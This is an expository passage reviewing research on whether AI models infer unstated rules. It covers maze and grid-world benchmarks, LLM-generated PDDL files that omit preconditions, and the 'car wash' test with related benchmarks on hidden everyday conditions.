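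Infants can also use surprise to decide what to investigate. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, showed 110 eleven-month-olds objects that behaved either normally or impossibly. The infants learned more about the objects that had behaved impossibly, and explored them more. According to Smithsonian Magazine, infants who saw a toy car pass through a wall later banged it, while those who saw it roll across a gap without falling later dropped it. Each action was suited to testing the rule the car had appeared to break. This simple form of learning by trial depends on an expectation, because without one the infant would have no reason to single out that car.

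### When the assumptions are wrong

In the platform game, misleading pictures slowed players down more than uninformative ones did. Dubey and colleagues drew the enemy and spikes as coins and ice cream, the ladders as fire, and the key and door as spikes and enemies. To win, a player had to climb the fire and touch things that looked deadly. Players took 6.1 minutes on average, compared with 4.3 when the objects were plain blocks. Players who avoided the key because it looked like spikes were over-applying a constraint.

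People who recognize an object correctly can still be misled if it works in an unusual way. In the version with odd controls, players could see the ladders and knew what they were for, but they took twice as long as in the original because pressing the up key was not enough to climb them. Reversing the arrow keys, or turning the whole game on its side so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about three minutes.

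Assumptions can also stop people from exploring. In a simple game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty-looking space, 30 people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her. This ended the game in what looked like success, and nothing in the game corrected them. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

People can quickly drop an assumption when they see clear evidence against it. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, showed adults and four- to six-year-olds an animated ball rolling behind a screen that hid two walls. People who had not seen where the ball ended up expected it to stop at the first wall. Others saw it stop at the second wall four or six times, as though it had passed through the first, and then tended to predict that new objects would do the same. Four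 examples worked about as well as six. People also applied the new rule to different objects and walls, but less strongly when the scene changed more. Liu and Xu caution that people may accept stranger events on a screen than in a room, so the result applies better to video games than to real corridors.

For the study's three rules about objects, which included solidity, about a third of participants accepted that objects could break them. Others looked for a way to keep the rule, for instance by suggesting that the first wall had a hole in it. Adults who explained the evidence away were less likely to predict that the next object would behave in the same strange way. This makes sense, because a hole in one wall is no reason to expect holes in the others.

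## What do maze and grid-world tests show about walls?

Researchers have tested language models and vision-language models on many mazes. In most of these tests, the prompt states that walls block movement, so the model doesn't have to infer it. The scores mainly measure whether a model can read the board, keep track of its position and find a route.

Some prompts state explicitly that walls are impassable. The one in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes the black walls as impassable and allows movement only along open paths. The text mazes in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) include a key that defines # as a wall that cannot be passed through. *Reciprocal World Models* (2026) instructs the model to enter a neighbouring cell only if no wall blocks the way. *MazeEval* (2025) makes the rule almost unnecessary. At each step, the model receives the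 number of cells it can move in each direction before reaching a wall, so a blocked direction shows up as zero.

Experimenters who want to measure how well a model plans have good reason to state the rules, because a misunderstanding about them would spoil the measurement. Dicke (2026), in *Navigating Task Complexity*, a thesis on directing robots with ordinary language, counts explicit constraints among the advantages of grid worlds. Other researchers add further written rules. In *Rule-Compliant Visual Spatial Planning for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, a rule may require the next move from an orange cell to be up. Such a test measures how well a model follows stated rules, which a model could do perfectly without inferring any unstated ones.

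Models sometimes break stated rules. Dicke had 226 newcomers write instructions for a robot, while a fixed prompt supplied the safety constraints. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which answers without reasoning first, was more likely to produce plans that led to collisions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons first, tended to refuse a task that was too hard for it instead of producing an unsafe plan. When the prompt contains the rule, a collision can come from misperceiving the scene or not using the rule, but it is not evidence that the model failed to infer the rule.

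### Planning straight from a picture

In baselines that Hao and colleagues published in 2025, models did badly even when they were given the rule. The models received a picture of the board, a description of the game and one worked example, and had to write out a plan. Across six grid worlds, GPT-5 succeeded 11.8% of the time on boards with familiar graphics and 10.0% on boards with new ones. The familiar graphics were familiar to another model that the researchers had trained, so GPT-5 had no particular advantage on either set. It did best on FrozenLake, at 30% with the familiar graphics, and scored 10% on Maze and 0% on Overcooked, a cooking game. Asking it to reason before answering raised its average on familiar graphics only to 12.7%. GPT-4o, an older model, averaged 1.3%.

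Hao and colleagues found that a major cause of failure in every game was that the models could not recognise and locate the objects. One example is the FrozenLake board on which GPT-5 imagined a hole below the start. The 4-by-4 board had seven holes. GPT-5 listed six, but only two were real, and three of the imaginary ones lay on the only safe route to the goal. GPT-5's description put holes in both cells next to the start, which left no safe first move.

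GPT-4o's results support the same conclusion. It solved 1% of Maze boards directly from the picture, but 87.5% when a specially trained model from the researchers' two-model system, VLMFP, described the board in words and GPT-4o wrote PDDL for a planning program. Two things changed in the second setup: GPT-4o received the board in words, and the planning program searched for the route. But the wall rule was available both times, so a missing rule can't explain the difference.

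The other reported cause of failure has more to do with unstated rules. In three of the games, the agent opens or picks up an object from an adjacent cell, but the models often assumed that it had to be in the same cell as the object. The game descriptions list the available actions but don't mention where the agent must stand. The worked example helped but didn't eliminate the error. So the models did get an unstated rule wrong, but it was about packages and printers instead of walls.

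### Separating sight from reasoning

Several benchmarks are designed to show which part of the task a model fails. VSP (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) breaks spatial planning into separate perception and reasoning tasks. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates perceiving the current state from predicting the next one. Its benchmark, WM-ABench, has 23 types of question drawn from six simulators. A typical prediction question shows a scene and asks which of several pictures shows it after a robot moves backward. The wrong answers show the result of a different action or a different starting scene, so a model can't succeed by picking the most plausible picture.

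The 11 models in WM-ABench date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best average on the perception questions, at 68.8%. On questions about where objects are, the models scored between 22% and 59%, compared with 92% for people and 25% for guessing. A model that can't tell where objects are will make poor predictions even if it understands physics well.

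In *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2025) removed the need to infer rules by giving the model a complete domain file along with the pictures and the goal. In this task, Vision-PDDL-Planning, the model either writes the plan itself or writes a problem file that a program uses to find the plan. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B on simulated blocks, on 102 block-stacking problems photographed in a robotics lab, and on 150 simulated household tasks. Direct planning had low success rates on all three sets, and writing the problem file worked much better. The claim in the title is probably too strong, because the researchers capped answers at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), which left little room for reasoning.

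With the rules supplied, the remaining errors were mostly missing facts. Qwen3-VL was markedly worse at describing the starting situation than at listing the objects or the goal, while GPT-5.2 was not. A common mistake was to record that a block was on the table but not that its top was clear. The planning program then treats the block as covered and rules out picking it up, whereas a missing wall leads it to allow moves that are impossible.

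*Lost in the Grid*, from November 2026, has the most informative results on mazes. Its prompt includes the rule that the player cannot walk into a wall. Models received the board as a picture or as text. They either wrote the whole plan at once or gave up to three moves at a time, seeing the new board after each set of moves.

| Model | Picture, whole plan at once | Picture, up to three moves at a time | Text, up to three moves at a time |
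|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 13.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 10.2% | 8.9% | 65.8% |

The two leading models solve nearly all ordinary mazes when told the wall rule, at least on boards up to 10 cells wide. Hao and colleagues used different boards, so the jump from GPT-5's 10% is only a rough measure of progress, but it is too large to dismiss. Even a strong model can still misread the maze image. When the maze had flat colours and no grid lines, GPT-6.1 gave the correct coordinates of a marked cell only 43.3% of the time. Printing row and column numbers along the edges raised this to 88.8%.

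The small Qwen model's main problem was also perceiving the maze. Adding printed row and column numbers raised its success at planning a whole maze from 13.8% to 38.7%. Fine-tuning only its vision component to read Sokoban boards, with no mazes in the training, raised it to 67.1%. Because this training did not change the part of the model that reasons, the model must already have been able to use the wall rule once it could locate the walls.

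Other small models failed even with text. In one Sokoban test, seven models had to predict the result of a single move, which was blocked in 60% of cases. Four of them did little better than guessing. When the experimenters replaced the board with a description in words of the two cells ahead of the player, three of those four scored between 89% and 98%, so they could apply the rules for walls and boxes but could not work out from the board what was in front of the player. The fourth, MiniCPM-V 4.6, never predicted a blocked move, even though the prompt stated the rule.

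### Mazes that leave the rule out

A few tests are less informative about walls. The maze instructions in *VisGym* (2026) identify the grey cells as walls and the white cells as paths, without adding that walls block movement. But an agent that hits a wall receives the message "Cannot move into a wall", so the rule is unstated only until the first collision. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to move left at step 9, received the message, and tried left again at steps 11, 13 and 17. *VisGym* attributes this to poor memory for which moves had failed. The model had already read the rule after step 9, so its later collisions don't show whether it could have inferred it.

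*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) comes closest to a maze test that omits the wall rule. The agent is told its goal and its six possible actions, but not what anything in the maze does. It sees the whole maze from above and pictures of the last three steps. No text reports whether a move worked, so the agent has to compare the pictures.

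| Model | Forward moves that hit a wall | Mazes solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82% | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52% | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 51% | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2% | 7 |

The last two rows are good evidence that the strongest models of late 2026 treat walls as barriers without a written rule. Neither model could have had so few collisions if it had treated walls as open floor. Most of their failures had other causes, mainly a switch that opens a gate. No model learned to use the switch well enough to solve a maze.

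The 82% for Opus 4.8 is harder to interpret. An episode ended only after 30 consecutive steps without any change, so an agent that misjudged its position once and kept pushing could add up to 30 collisions to its total. This seems to have happened often, since collisions made up more than half of the last 30 actions in 41 of Opus 4.8's 46 failed mazes. The model also reasoned less after a move that changed nothing (a median of 234 tokens) than after one that made progress (579).

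Trial runs on 15 other mazes suggest that the three older models had trouble reading the pictures. Together they succeeded in 27 of 45 attempts when a text description of the current state accompanied the picture, and in only 5 without it. Explaining the keys, doors and switches did not help, as the models succeeded in 25 attempts. The explanations did not cover walls, so the trial runs don't show how stating the wall rule would have affected the results.

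The newer models' caution may come from prior knowledge of MiniGrid, the widely used toolkit on which the mazes are built. In MiniGrid, an agent picks up a key from the neighbouring cell, but in these mazes it has to stand on the key. Opus 5.5 tried to pick up a key from the neighbouring cell 570 times and while standing on it only 7 times. Hao and colleagues saw the reverse mistake, in which models stood on objects they should have operated from a neighbouring cell. If Opus 5.5 was applying MiniGrid's rule about keys, it may have been applying its rule about walls too. That prior knowledge would still be useful, but it might not extend to an obstacle that MiniGrid doesn't have.

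### Mazes in which walls can be crossed

In the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, the rules are rows of word blocks on the board, which the player can push. Walls stop the player only while the blocks "wall", "is" and "stop" are in line. *Baba Is AI* (2024) turned a simplified version into a benchmark. In some of its puzzles, the player must push these blocks out of line and walk through the wall. GPT-4o and two Gemini 1.5 models failed badly when they had to change and combine rules. These are old models, and the test changes the wall rule but doesn't hide it. The text version in *BALROG* (2024) lists the rules in force. It leaves out the edges of the grid, but its results are for whole puzzles, so they don't show how often models tried to walk off the board.

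*Baba is LLM* (2025) reports that models commonly treated the player's character as unable to move unless the board contained the rule "Baba is move", although moving is part of the game's default behaviour. Because so many of the game's rules are written on the board, the models seem to have treated anything unwritten as forbidden. A planner that over-applied constraints in this way would avoid hidden walls only because it would not move at all.

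### A comparison that would isolate inference

No published experiment appears to test AI planners on the same mazes with the wall rule stated and with it omitted. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) has a design that such an experiment could follow. It compares language models' performance under ordinary and altered assumptions, and separately checks whether the models understood the altered ones.

A 3-by-3 grid would be enough to illustrate the test. Half of the boards would have a wall at row 1, column 2, and the other half would have a "zone-7" there, a term nobody has expectations about. For each kind of board, one version of the prompt would state that the agent cannot enter that cell, and another would leave this out. The model would have to give its shortest complete plan before getting any feedback, since a single collision could teach it the rule.

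If A is the percentage of plans that go around the cell, a simple measure of inference is:

```
A(wall, rule omitted) − A(zone-7, rule omitted)
```

A model that avoids 95% of unexplained walls scores 85 points if it also avoids 10% of unexplained zones, but only 5 if it avoids 90% of them. In the second case, it would have taken the detour for almost any marked cell. Comparing all four conditions narrows down the explanation further.

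| Wall, rule stated | Zone-7, rule stated | Wall, rule omitted | Zone-7, rule omitted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| around | around | around | through | The model uses stated rules and infers the one about walls. |
| around | around | through | through | It uses stated rules but doesn't infer missing ones. |
| around | around | around | around | It avoids anything marked. |
| around | through | around | through | It reacts to the word "wall" and ignores the written rule. |
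| through | through | through | through | It can't read the board or can't use rules on it. |

A classical planning program, which ignores what the labels mean, would produce the second pattern. The third pattern may reflect a reasonable inference, following Grice, that nobody would mention zone-7 unless it mattered. Adding several other marks to the board and telling the model that some are decoration would make that inference less reasonable. The experimenter should also supply the board as text and ask what each cell contains, to check that a model that goes through a wall can identify the wall.

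The remaining condition is a wall that the agent can cross. If the prompt states this, a model that still takes the detour is over-applying the usual rule. A model that shows the first pattern in the table could still make this mistake, because it might correctly infer that walls block movement but be unable to drop that assumption when told otherwise. If the prompt doesn't mention that the wall is crossable, going around is the sensible first guess, and an experimenter should not count it as an error. The model could discover the shortcut only by walking into the wall, which is worth trying when the penalty for collisions is small and the detour is long.

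## Can models supply missing preconditions when they write formal rules?

A language model can translate a task description into PDDL and leave the search for a plan to a planning program. The main attraction is that the program checks every precondition at every step, which language models have often done badly. In *ActionReasoningBench*, Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024) gave models the rules of 13 planning domains and asked whether particular actions were possible after earlier ones. On true-or-false questions, GPT-4o was right 79.8% of the time after one action but 55.1% after ten, which is too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing.

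The program can apply only the rules in the file, though. If the description leaves out that walls block movement, the model has to add the rule when it writes the move action. Without the precondition `(not (wall ?to))`, the program sends the agent in the 3-by-3 grid through the wall, even if the problem file lists the wall. Each move in that plan satisfies every precondition in the file, so the plan is formally valid and the program reports no error.

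### Why nothing raises an alarm

Mahdavi, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Translation and Planning*, measured how often a damaged domain file keeps a planning program from finding a plan. They randomly deleted terms from the actions' preconditions and effects in correct files for 15 environments. The program failed 14% of the time on average with one term missing, and about 30% of the time with three missing.

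Mahdavi and colleagues present these failures as a sign of how fragile domain files are. For unstated rules, the other 86% of cases are more worrying, because the program returned a plan even though part of the description was missing. Some of those plans would still have worked, since not every rule matters to every task, but the program could not identify which ones.

A missing precondition should not cause a planning failure. Any plan that was legal with the precondition is still legal without it, so deleting it can only add plans. Deleting the wall rule, for example, just makes the task look easier. The failures must have come from missing effects, or from searches that became too large to finish. If the move action no longer puts the robot in the new room, the robot can never arrive anywhere, and the program will usually report that no plan exists.

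More checks do not necessarily help. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues ran each generated problem file through a syntax check, a check against the domain file, a planning program, a plan validator and a second language model acting as a critic. Files could pass all five and still differ from the reference version of the task. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 mini, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern.

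That pipeline starts from a correct domain file, so its models never have to supply a rule. But a critic like the one it uses would struggle to catch missing rules that the description doesn't state. The critic must base every complaint on explicit evidence in the description or the files, and report an ambiguity instead of inventing a mismatch. If a description never mentions that walls block movement, a critic following these instructions has little basis for objecting to a file that also leaves it out.

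### How often do models add what the text omits?

The closest thing to a direct test is an early study by Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues (2023), *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*. They had GPT-4 write PDDL for 41 actions from descriptions that stated only some of the constraints. The PDDL contained 59 errors, about 1.4 per action. In one case, the definition of picking up an object did not require that nothing be stacked on top of it, so a planning program using it could pull the bottom plate out of a pile.

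With minimal descriptions, GPT-4 made about 45 errors in the household domain alone. That total combines every kind of mistake, so it doesn't show how many omitted preconditions GPT-4 restored. To measure that, an experimenter would have to delete known preconditions from the descriptions and check whether the model's formal rules include them. The experimenter would also have to count the false preconditions the model added, because a model that restores 18 of 20 deleted preconditions has done well if it invents one, but not if it invents 30.

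Guan and colleagues report that 59 messages from people fixed 56 factual errors, roughly one message per error, so someone had to notice nearly every mistake individually. A reviewer may easily overlook a missing wall rule because it seems too obvious to mention, which is also why whoever wrote the description left it out.

Several later systems are designed to need less expert help. *NL2Plan* (Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp, 2024) starts from minimal text descriptions, so its language model has to fill in much of the domain. *Planning in the Dark* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn) has the model write several candidate definitions of each action, because one expert's reading of an ambiguous description may not match what the user meant. This could help with walls if at least one candidate contains the wall precondition. But something still has to select that candidate, and a planning program would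 find a plan with or without the precondition.

Another approach is to make the model consider properties that the text doesn't mention. In *LLM-based Open Domain Planning by Leveraging Entity-Attribute-Level Domain Models*, Rao, He and colleagues build action definitions around objects' implicit physical properties. Solidity is one such property, and a model that records it for each object is closer to capturing the rule that walls are impassable than one that records only the object's location. In *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned one model to predict preconditions and another to predict effects. In tests with human participants, the models' output agreed with how people understand the world. This is good evidence that the preconditions were generally sensible, but they could still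 be wrong in a particular game, such as one where the player can walk through walls.

*Generating Domain Models for Automated Planning from Natural Language Descriptions* also relies mainly on human judgement. It builds domain files for 30 tasks from Text2World, a benchmark for this kind of translation. Human experts and a language model judged the files syntactically correct and semantically coherent. A move action without the wall precondition would probably pass both tests, because it correctly describes how an agent moves across an open board. Coherence is therefore a weak test of whether a file contains the rules of a particular environment.

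Many of these tests use standard planning domains, whose PDDL files have been public for years, so a model may have memorized a precondition instead of inferring it. Rosa and colleagues note that models perform substantially worse on open-domain procedural text, for which Zhang and colleagues published a dataset in 2024. Unfamiliar procedures are a better test of inference, but a model could write a wrong file for them because it misread the text, not only because it failed to infer a precondition.

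### Checking the file against the environment

A more reliable way to find a missing rule is to compare the generated file with the environment itself. Mahdavi and colleagues do this with random sequences of actions, which they call exploration walks. They take walks that are legal in the environment and measure what fraction are also legal under the generated file. They then do the reverse, taking walks that are legal under the file and trying them in the environment. The exploration-walk score is the harmonic mean of the two rates:

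```
score = 2 / (1/A + 1/B)

A = share of walks legal in the environment that are legal under the file
B = share of walks legal under the file that are legal in the environment
```

On the 3-by-3 grid, a file without the wall precondition scores 0.67 for walks of one step from the start. The only legal move in the environment is down, and the file allows it, so A is 1. The file also allows a move right, which the wall blocks, so only half the moves it allows are legal and B is 0.5. The score is therefore 2 / (1 + 2).

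The full score averages each rate over walks of different lengths. A stays at 1 because the file allows every move the environment allows. B is still 0.5 for two-step walks, since an agent that has gone down cannot hit the wall on its next move. It drops to 0.375 for three-step walks, when the agent may be back at the start or in the centre cell, directly below the wall. Averaging over all three lengths gives a B of about 0.46 and a score of 0.63.

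A file that is too strict can get the same score as one that is too lenient. If the cell holds only a painted stripe but the file treats it as a wall, then for one-step walks A is 0.5 and B is 1, so the score is again 0.67. Checking A and B separately shows which error occurred, because a low B means the file missed a constraint and a low A means it applied one where it shouldn't have.

The harmonic mean also prevents a file from scoring well by allowing everything. Such a file would have an A of 1, so the ordinary average of the two rates would be at least 0.5 however badly the file matched the environment, whereas the harmonic mean is close to zero when either rate is close to zero.

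Mahdavi and colleagues use the score to guide repairs. GPT-4 writes several candidate problem files and domain files, and the program keeps the domain file with the best score. It then gives GPT-4 a walk up to the first action that failed and a description of the state at that point, and GPT-4 edits the file. The cycle can repeat for up to four rounds. In Termes, a domain in which a robot builds with blocks, a climb that was legal in the environment failed under the generated file because GPT-4 had written the height condition backwards. GPT-4 corrected the condition after receiving this feedback.

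The researchers tested 10 domains with 10 tasks each and reported the best of four runs, so the results look somewhat better than those of a typical run. The method solved 66% of tasks, compared with 29% when GPT-4 wrote plans directly after reasoning step by step. A version with only one candidate at a time solved 34%. The paper describes that version both as having no refinement and as the full method with single samples, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from feedback.

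The results also show how loosely solving tasks is connected to having the right rules. These are some of the 10 domains:

| Domain | One candidate: tasks solved | One candidate: score | Several candidates: tasks solved | Several candidates: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie | 100% | 0.07 | 100% | 0.85 |
| Grippers | 10% | 0.39 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Hiking | 0% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Barman | 0% | 0.93 | 0% | 1.00 |
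| Average of all 10 | 34% | 0.53 | 66% | 0.84 |

In Movie, a file that matched the environment very poorly still solved every task, while files with perfect scores in Hiking and Barman solved none. The researchers found that files with scores that high usually differed from the correct one in only a few details, but those can be enough to make every plan fail.

The descriptions given to GPT-4 stated each action's preconditions, so the experiment did not test whether it could infer omitted rules. The same comparison could still reveal an omission, because a walk into an unmentioned wall would fail in the environment. Hao and colleagues use the exploration-walk score without access to the environment. A fine-tuned vision-language model predicts the outcomes instead, so the score can reveal an omitted rule only if that model predicts the rule's effects correctly.

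Random walks can miss unstated rules in two ways. They may never reach the place where a rule applies, such as a wall at the far end of a large maze, and Mahdavi and colleagues acknowledge that random exploration may be insufficient. Random walks also detect only rules that the environment enforces, so a file that omits the rule on a "do not enter" sign can still get a perfect score.

### Stated rules that do not reach the file

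Even when the description states a rule, the model may write a precondition that is too weak to enforce it. In Grippers, robots carry balls between rooms, and each robot has two grippers. The description states that a robot can pick up a ball only if the specified gripper is free. GPT-4 often wrote this condition as `(free ?g)`, which doesn't specify whose gripper is free, so one robot could pick up a ball with another robot's gripper. The correct version is `(free ?r ?g)`, where `?r` is the robot.

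*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested this systematically with a benchmark called CoPE. The benchmark adds a one-sentence constraint to each problem in two standard domains, one about stacking blocks and one about finding a coin in a house. The constraint changes the starting state or the goal, or limits which actions the plan may use or which states it may pass through. The models either wrote a plan directly or wrote formal files for a solver.

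In one example, a red block sits on a blue one and the task is to reverse them. Without a constraint, this takes four actions: take the red block off, put it down, pick up the blue block and place it on the red one. If a rule requires whoever moves the red block to move a nearby yellow block immediately afterwards, the plan becomes two actions longer. If the rule is instead that no stack may ever be more than one block high, the task becomes impossible. The planning program should then report that no plan exists if the file is correct, but it produces the usual four-action plan if the file omits the rule. Someone who saw only the output might therefore think the correct file was the faulty one.

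Adding a single sentence often halved the models' success rate. Performance dropped by around 30% even for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model tested. Models that planned directly may have done worse partly because the planning problems were harder. That is less likely to explain the drop for models that wrote PDDL, because the planning program searched for the plan. Their main difficulty was writing the constraint correctly.

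Huang and colleagues also let the models revise their files up to three times using error messages. Most of the remaining mistakes were about meaning, such as missing or incorrect predicates (the terms a file uses to describe the state). Unlike a missing bracket, a missing constraint does not produce an error message.

Models did consistently worse with PDDL 3.0, which is designed to express constraints on the whole course of a plan, than with ordinary PDDL, because they made more syntax errors. Writing the file without the constraint and then editing it to add the constraint helped in some cases but not others. Overall, models did better when they planned directly than when they wrote formal files, so for these problems the planning program's reliability did not make up for mistakes in translation.

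On larger problems with 50 blocks, models that wrote formal files did better than models that planned directly, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers added constraints. The same happened when they replaced the names of blocks, actions and properties with nonsense words. Without constraints, models that wrote formal files did about as well as before, while models that planned directly did far worse. With constraints, the success rate of the models that wrote formal files fell by two thirds or more. Block stacking may be so common in training data that a model can recognise it under any names and reproduce the usual file. It would still have to work out a new constraint from the text.

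## Do models notice an unstated condition in an everyday request?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four AI assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), the post drew 943 comments on the technology forum Hacker News, where commenters repeatedly discussed whether language models can infer prerequisites that people take for granted.

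The question is a very small planning problem. Walking moves the person to the car wash, while driving moves the person and the car. Washing the car could look like this in a domain file:

```
(:action wash
  :parameters (?car)
  :precondition (and (at person car-wash) (at ?car car-wash))
  :effect (clean ?car))
```

If a planner leaves out the unstated precondition that the car must be at the car wash, walking and driving both appear to lead to a clean car, and walking 50 metres is easier. The question also doesn't state that the car is at home. If the car were already at the car wash, walking would be correct.

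Mazes require a model to read a board and track its position, but this question is a sentence or two of plain text and needs one step of reasoning. A wrong answer therefore probably means that the model either didn't infer the precondition or didn't use it, rather than that it misread the scene.

### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Later that month, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported the results of asking 53 models the same question through Opper, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single try, 42 chose to walk. When Wunderlich asked every model ten more times, five chose to drive every time, 15 sometimes and 33 never. The five that always chose to drive were Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). GPT-5 chose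 to drive seven times out of ten.

Some models gave the right answer for the wrong reason. Perplexity's Sonar chose to drive because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten-run test, it made the same argument every time but recommended walking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer to the right reasoning, noting that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but it still wrongly chose to walk.

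People found the question harder than Wunderlich expected. The survey company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% chose to drive. Some of the others may have clicked without thinking, but the wording may also have misled them. On Grice's account of conversation, someone who asks whether to walk or drive implies that both would work, so a cooperative listener might assume that the car is already at the car wash. The question therefore tests both whether someone knows what washing a car requires and whether they can resist a misleading suggestion.

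Horrocks tried a similar question in consumer chat apps in May 2026, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*. Of 51 new runs, 21 failed outright. With reasoning off, four OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, gave the same wrong answer word for word. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 was the only OpenAI model that failed. Claude Opus 4.7 passed in the mode that lets it decide how much to reason. Each result comes from a single run, however, and Wunderlich's ten-run test showed that single runs are unreliable. Horrocks also acknowledges that some models may have been trained on the question, which had been famous for months.

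Tang (2026) points out in *BrainBench*, a larger set of brainteasers, that one question also reveals little about how widespread the problem is. Measuring that requires many different requests, including some with no hidden condition.

### Does the answer depend on the car or on the distance?

Li and colleagues examined the original question more closely in *The Model Says Walk*, which they later revised substantially. Using seven models whose weights anyone can download, they compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

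```
score = log p(walk) − log p(drive)
```

A positive score means the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". For example, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 2.2 on the car-wash question, so it gave "walk" about nine times the probability of "drive" (e^2.2 ≈ 9).

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same question about going out for coffee, where distance should matter. If a model understood that the car had to be at the car wash, its score for the car wash would stay below zero at every distance, while its score for coffee would start high and fall as the distance increased.

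| Model | Car wash: score at 10 m | Coffee: score at 10 m | Car wash: shortest distance at which it prefers driving | Coffee: shortest distance at which it prefers driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | none up to 100 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

In every model, the car-wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee score, with a correlation between 0.80 and 0.97. All seven models favoured driving more for a car wash than for a coffee shop, but the purpose of the trip only shifted their preference, although it should have settled the answer. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the only model to prefer driving from 10 metres, slightly preferred walking when the task was to replace a flat tyre at a shop 10 metres away.

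These scores measure a model's first inclination, because the method doesn't let the model write anything before it answers. The results also depend on the set-up. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving for all six phrasings of the question here, but chose it in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs.

Models did better with other unstated conditions. In one test, five of six models rejected a cheaper business that could not provide the service, at every price. In another, the person had bought something too large to carry, and four of six models gave the right answer at every distance. So these models can let an unstated condition override a tempting cue, but they often fail to when the condition is that the car must be there.

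### Which conditions do models miss?

To test more kinds of request, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB, which has 500 prompts. Most of them combine an unstated condition with a cue that points the wrong way, such as a short distance, a low price, a quick method or a business whose name sounds right. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times. These are their average scores on the 142 basic prompts in which the condition applies:

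| Type of condition | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | The shop is already closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station does not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is not fit to drive | 93.3% |

Presence was the hardest for most models, though scores ranged from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Presence may be hard because nothing in the prompt sounds like an obstacle. A sofa or a flat tyre immediately suggests a problem, whereas a car that needs washing doesn't.

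The first version of the study made the results sound worse. Its headline result was that no model scored above 75%, but it counted a prompt as correct only if all ten answers were correct. It also combined all 500 prompts, including ones with no hidden condition. When the hidden condition applied, individual answers were correct 84.2% of the time on average.

Two other early findings changed in the revision. The first version reported that stronger cues did not reliably cause more errors. But across 19 scenarios that had strong, medium and weak versions of the same cue, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% as the cue weakened. The first version also reported that the distance influenced the car-wash answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal did. That ratio depended heavily on how the researchers altered the wording. For Qwen3.5-27B, it was 9.2 when they changed the distance to 100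 km and the goal to buying a coffee, but 1.2 when they replaced both with vaguer phrases. The researchers now treat the ratio as a rough ranking.

The models struggled most with the prompts meant to detect over-applied constraints. These are versions of nearly every HOB scenario, rewritten so that the condition no longer applies. Twelve of the 14 models did worse on them, which suggests that they often chose the cautious answer with or without a reason.

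But the rewrites changed too many other details. In one original, someone needs to get a car washed before a road trip. In the rewrite, the person is picking up a gift card from the car wash for a friend's birthday. Any of these differences could affect the answer. In an audit of 100 such pairs, the two versions differed in length by ten words on average, and only four pairs met the researchers' later standard for a minimal pair, in which the two texts differ only in the fact under test.

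### Changing one fact at a time

The revised study therefore relies mainly on CORE-100, a new benchmark of 100 scenarios, each with one version in which the constraint holds and another in which it doesn't. Both versions have the same goal and the same two possible actions, and their lengths can differ by at most two words. In such a pair, the question could be whether to walk or drive to get a car washed, with the car at home in one version and already at the car wash in the other.

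Five people rated every version. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five preferred one action when the constraint held, and at least four preferred the other when it didn't. Two auditors also had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

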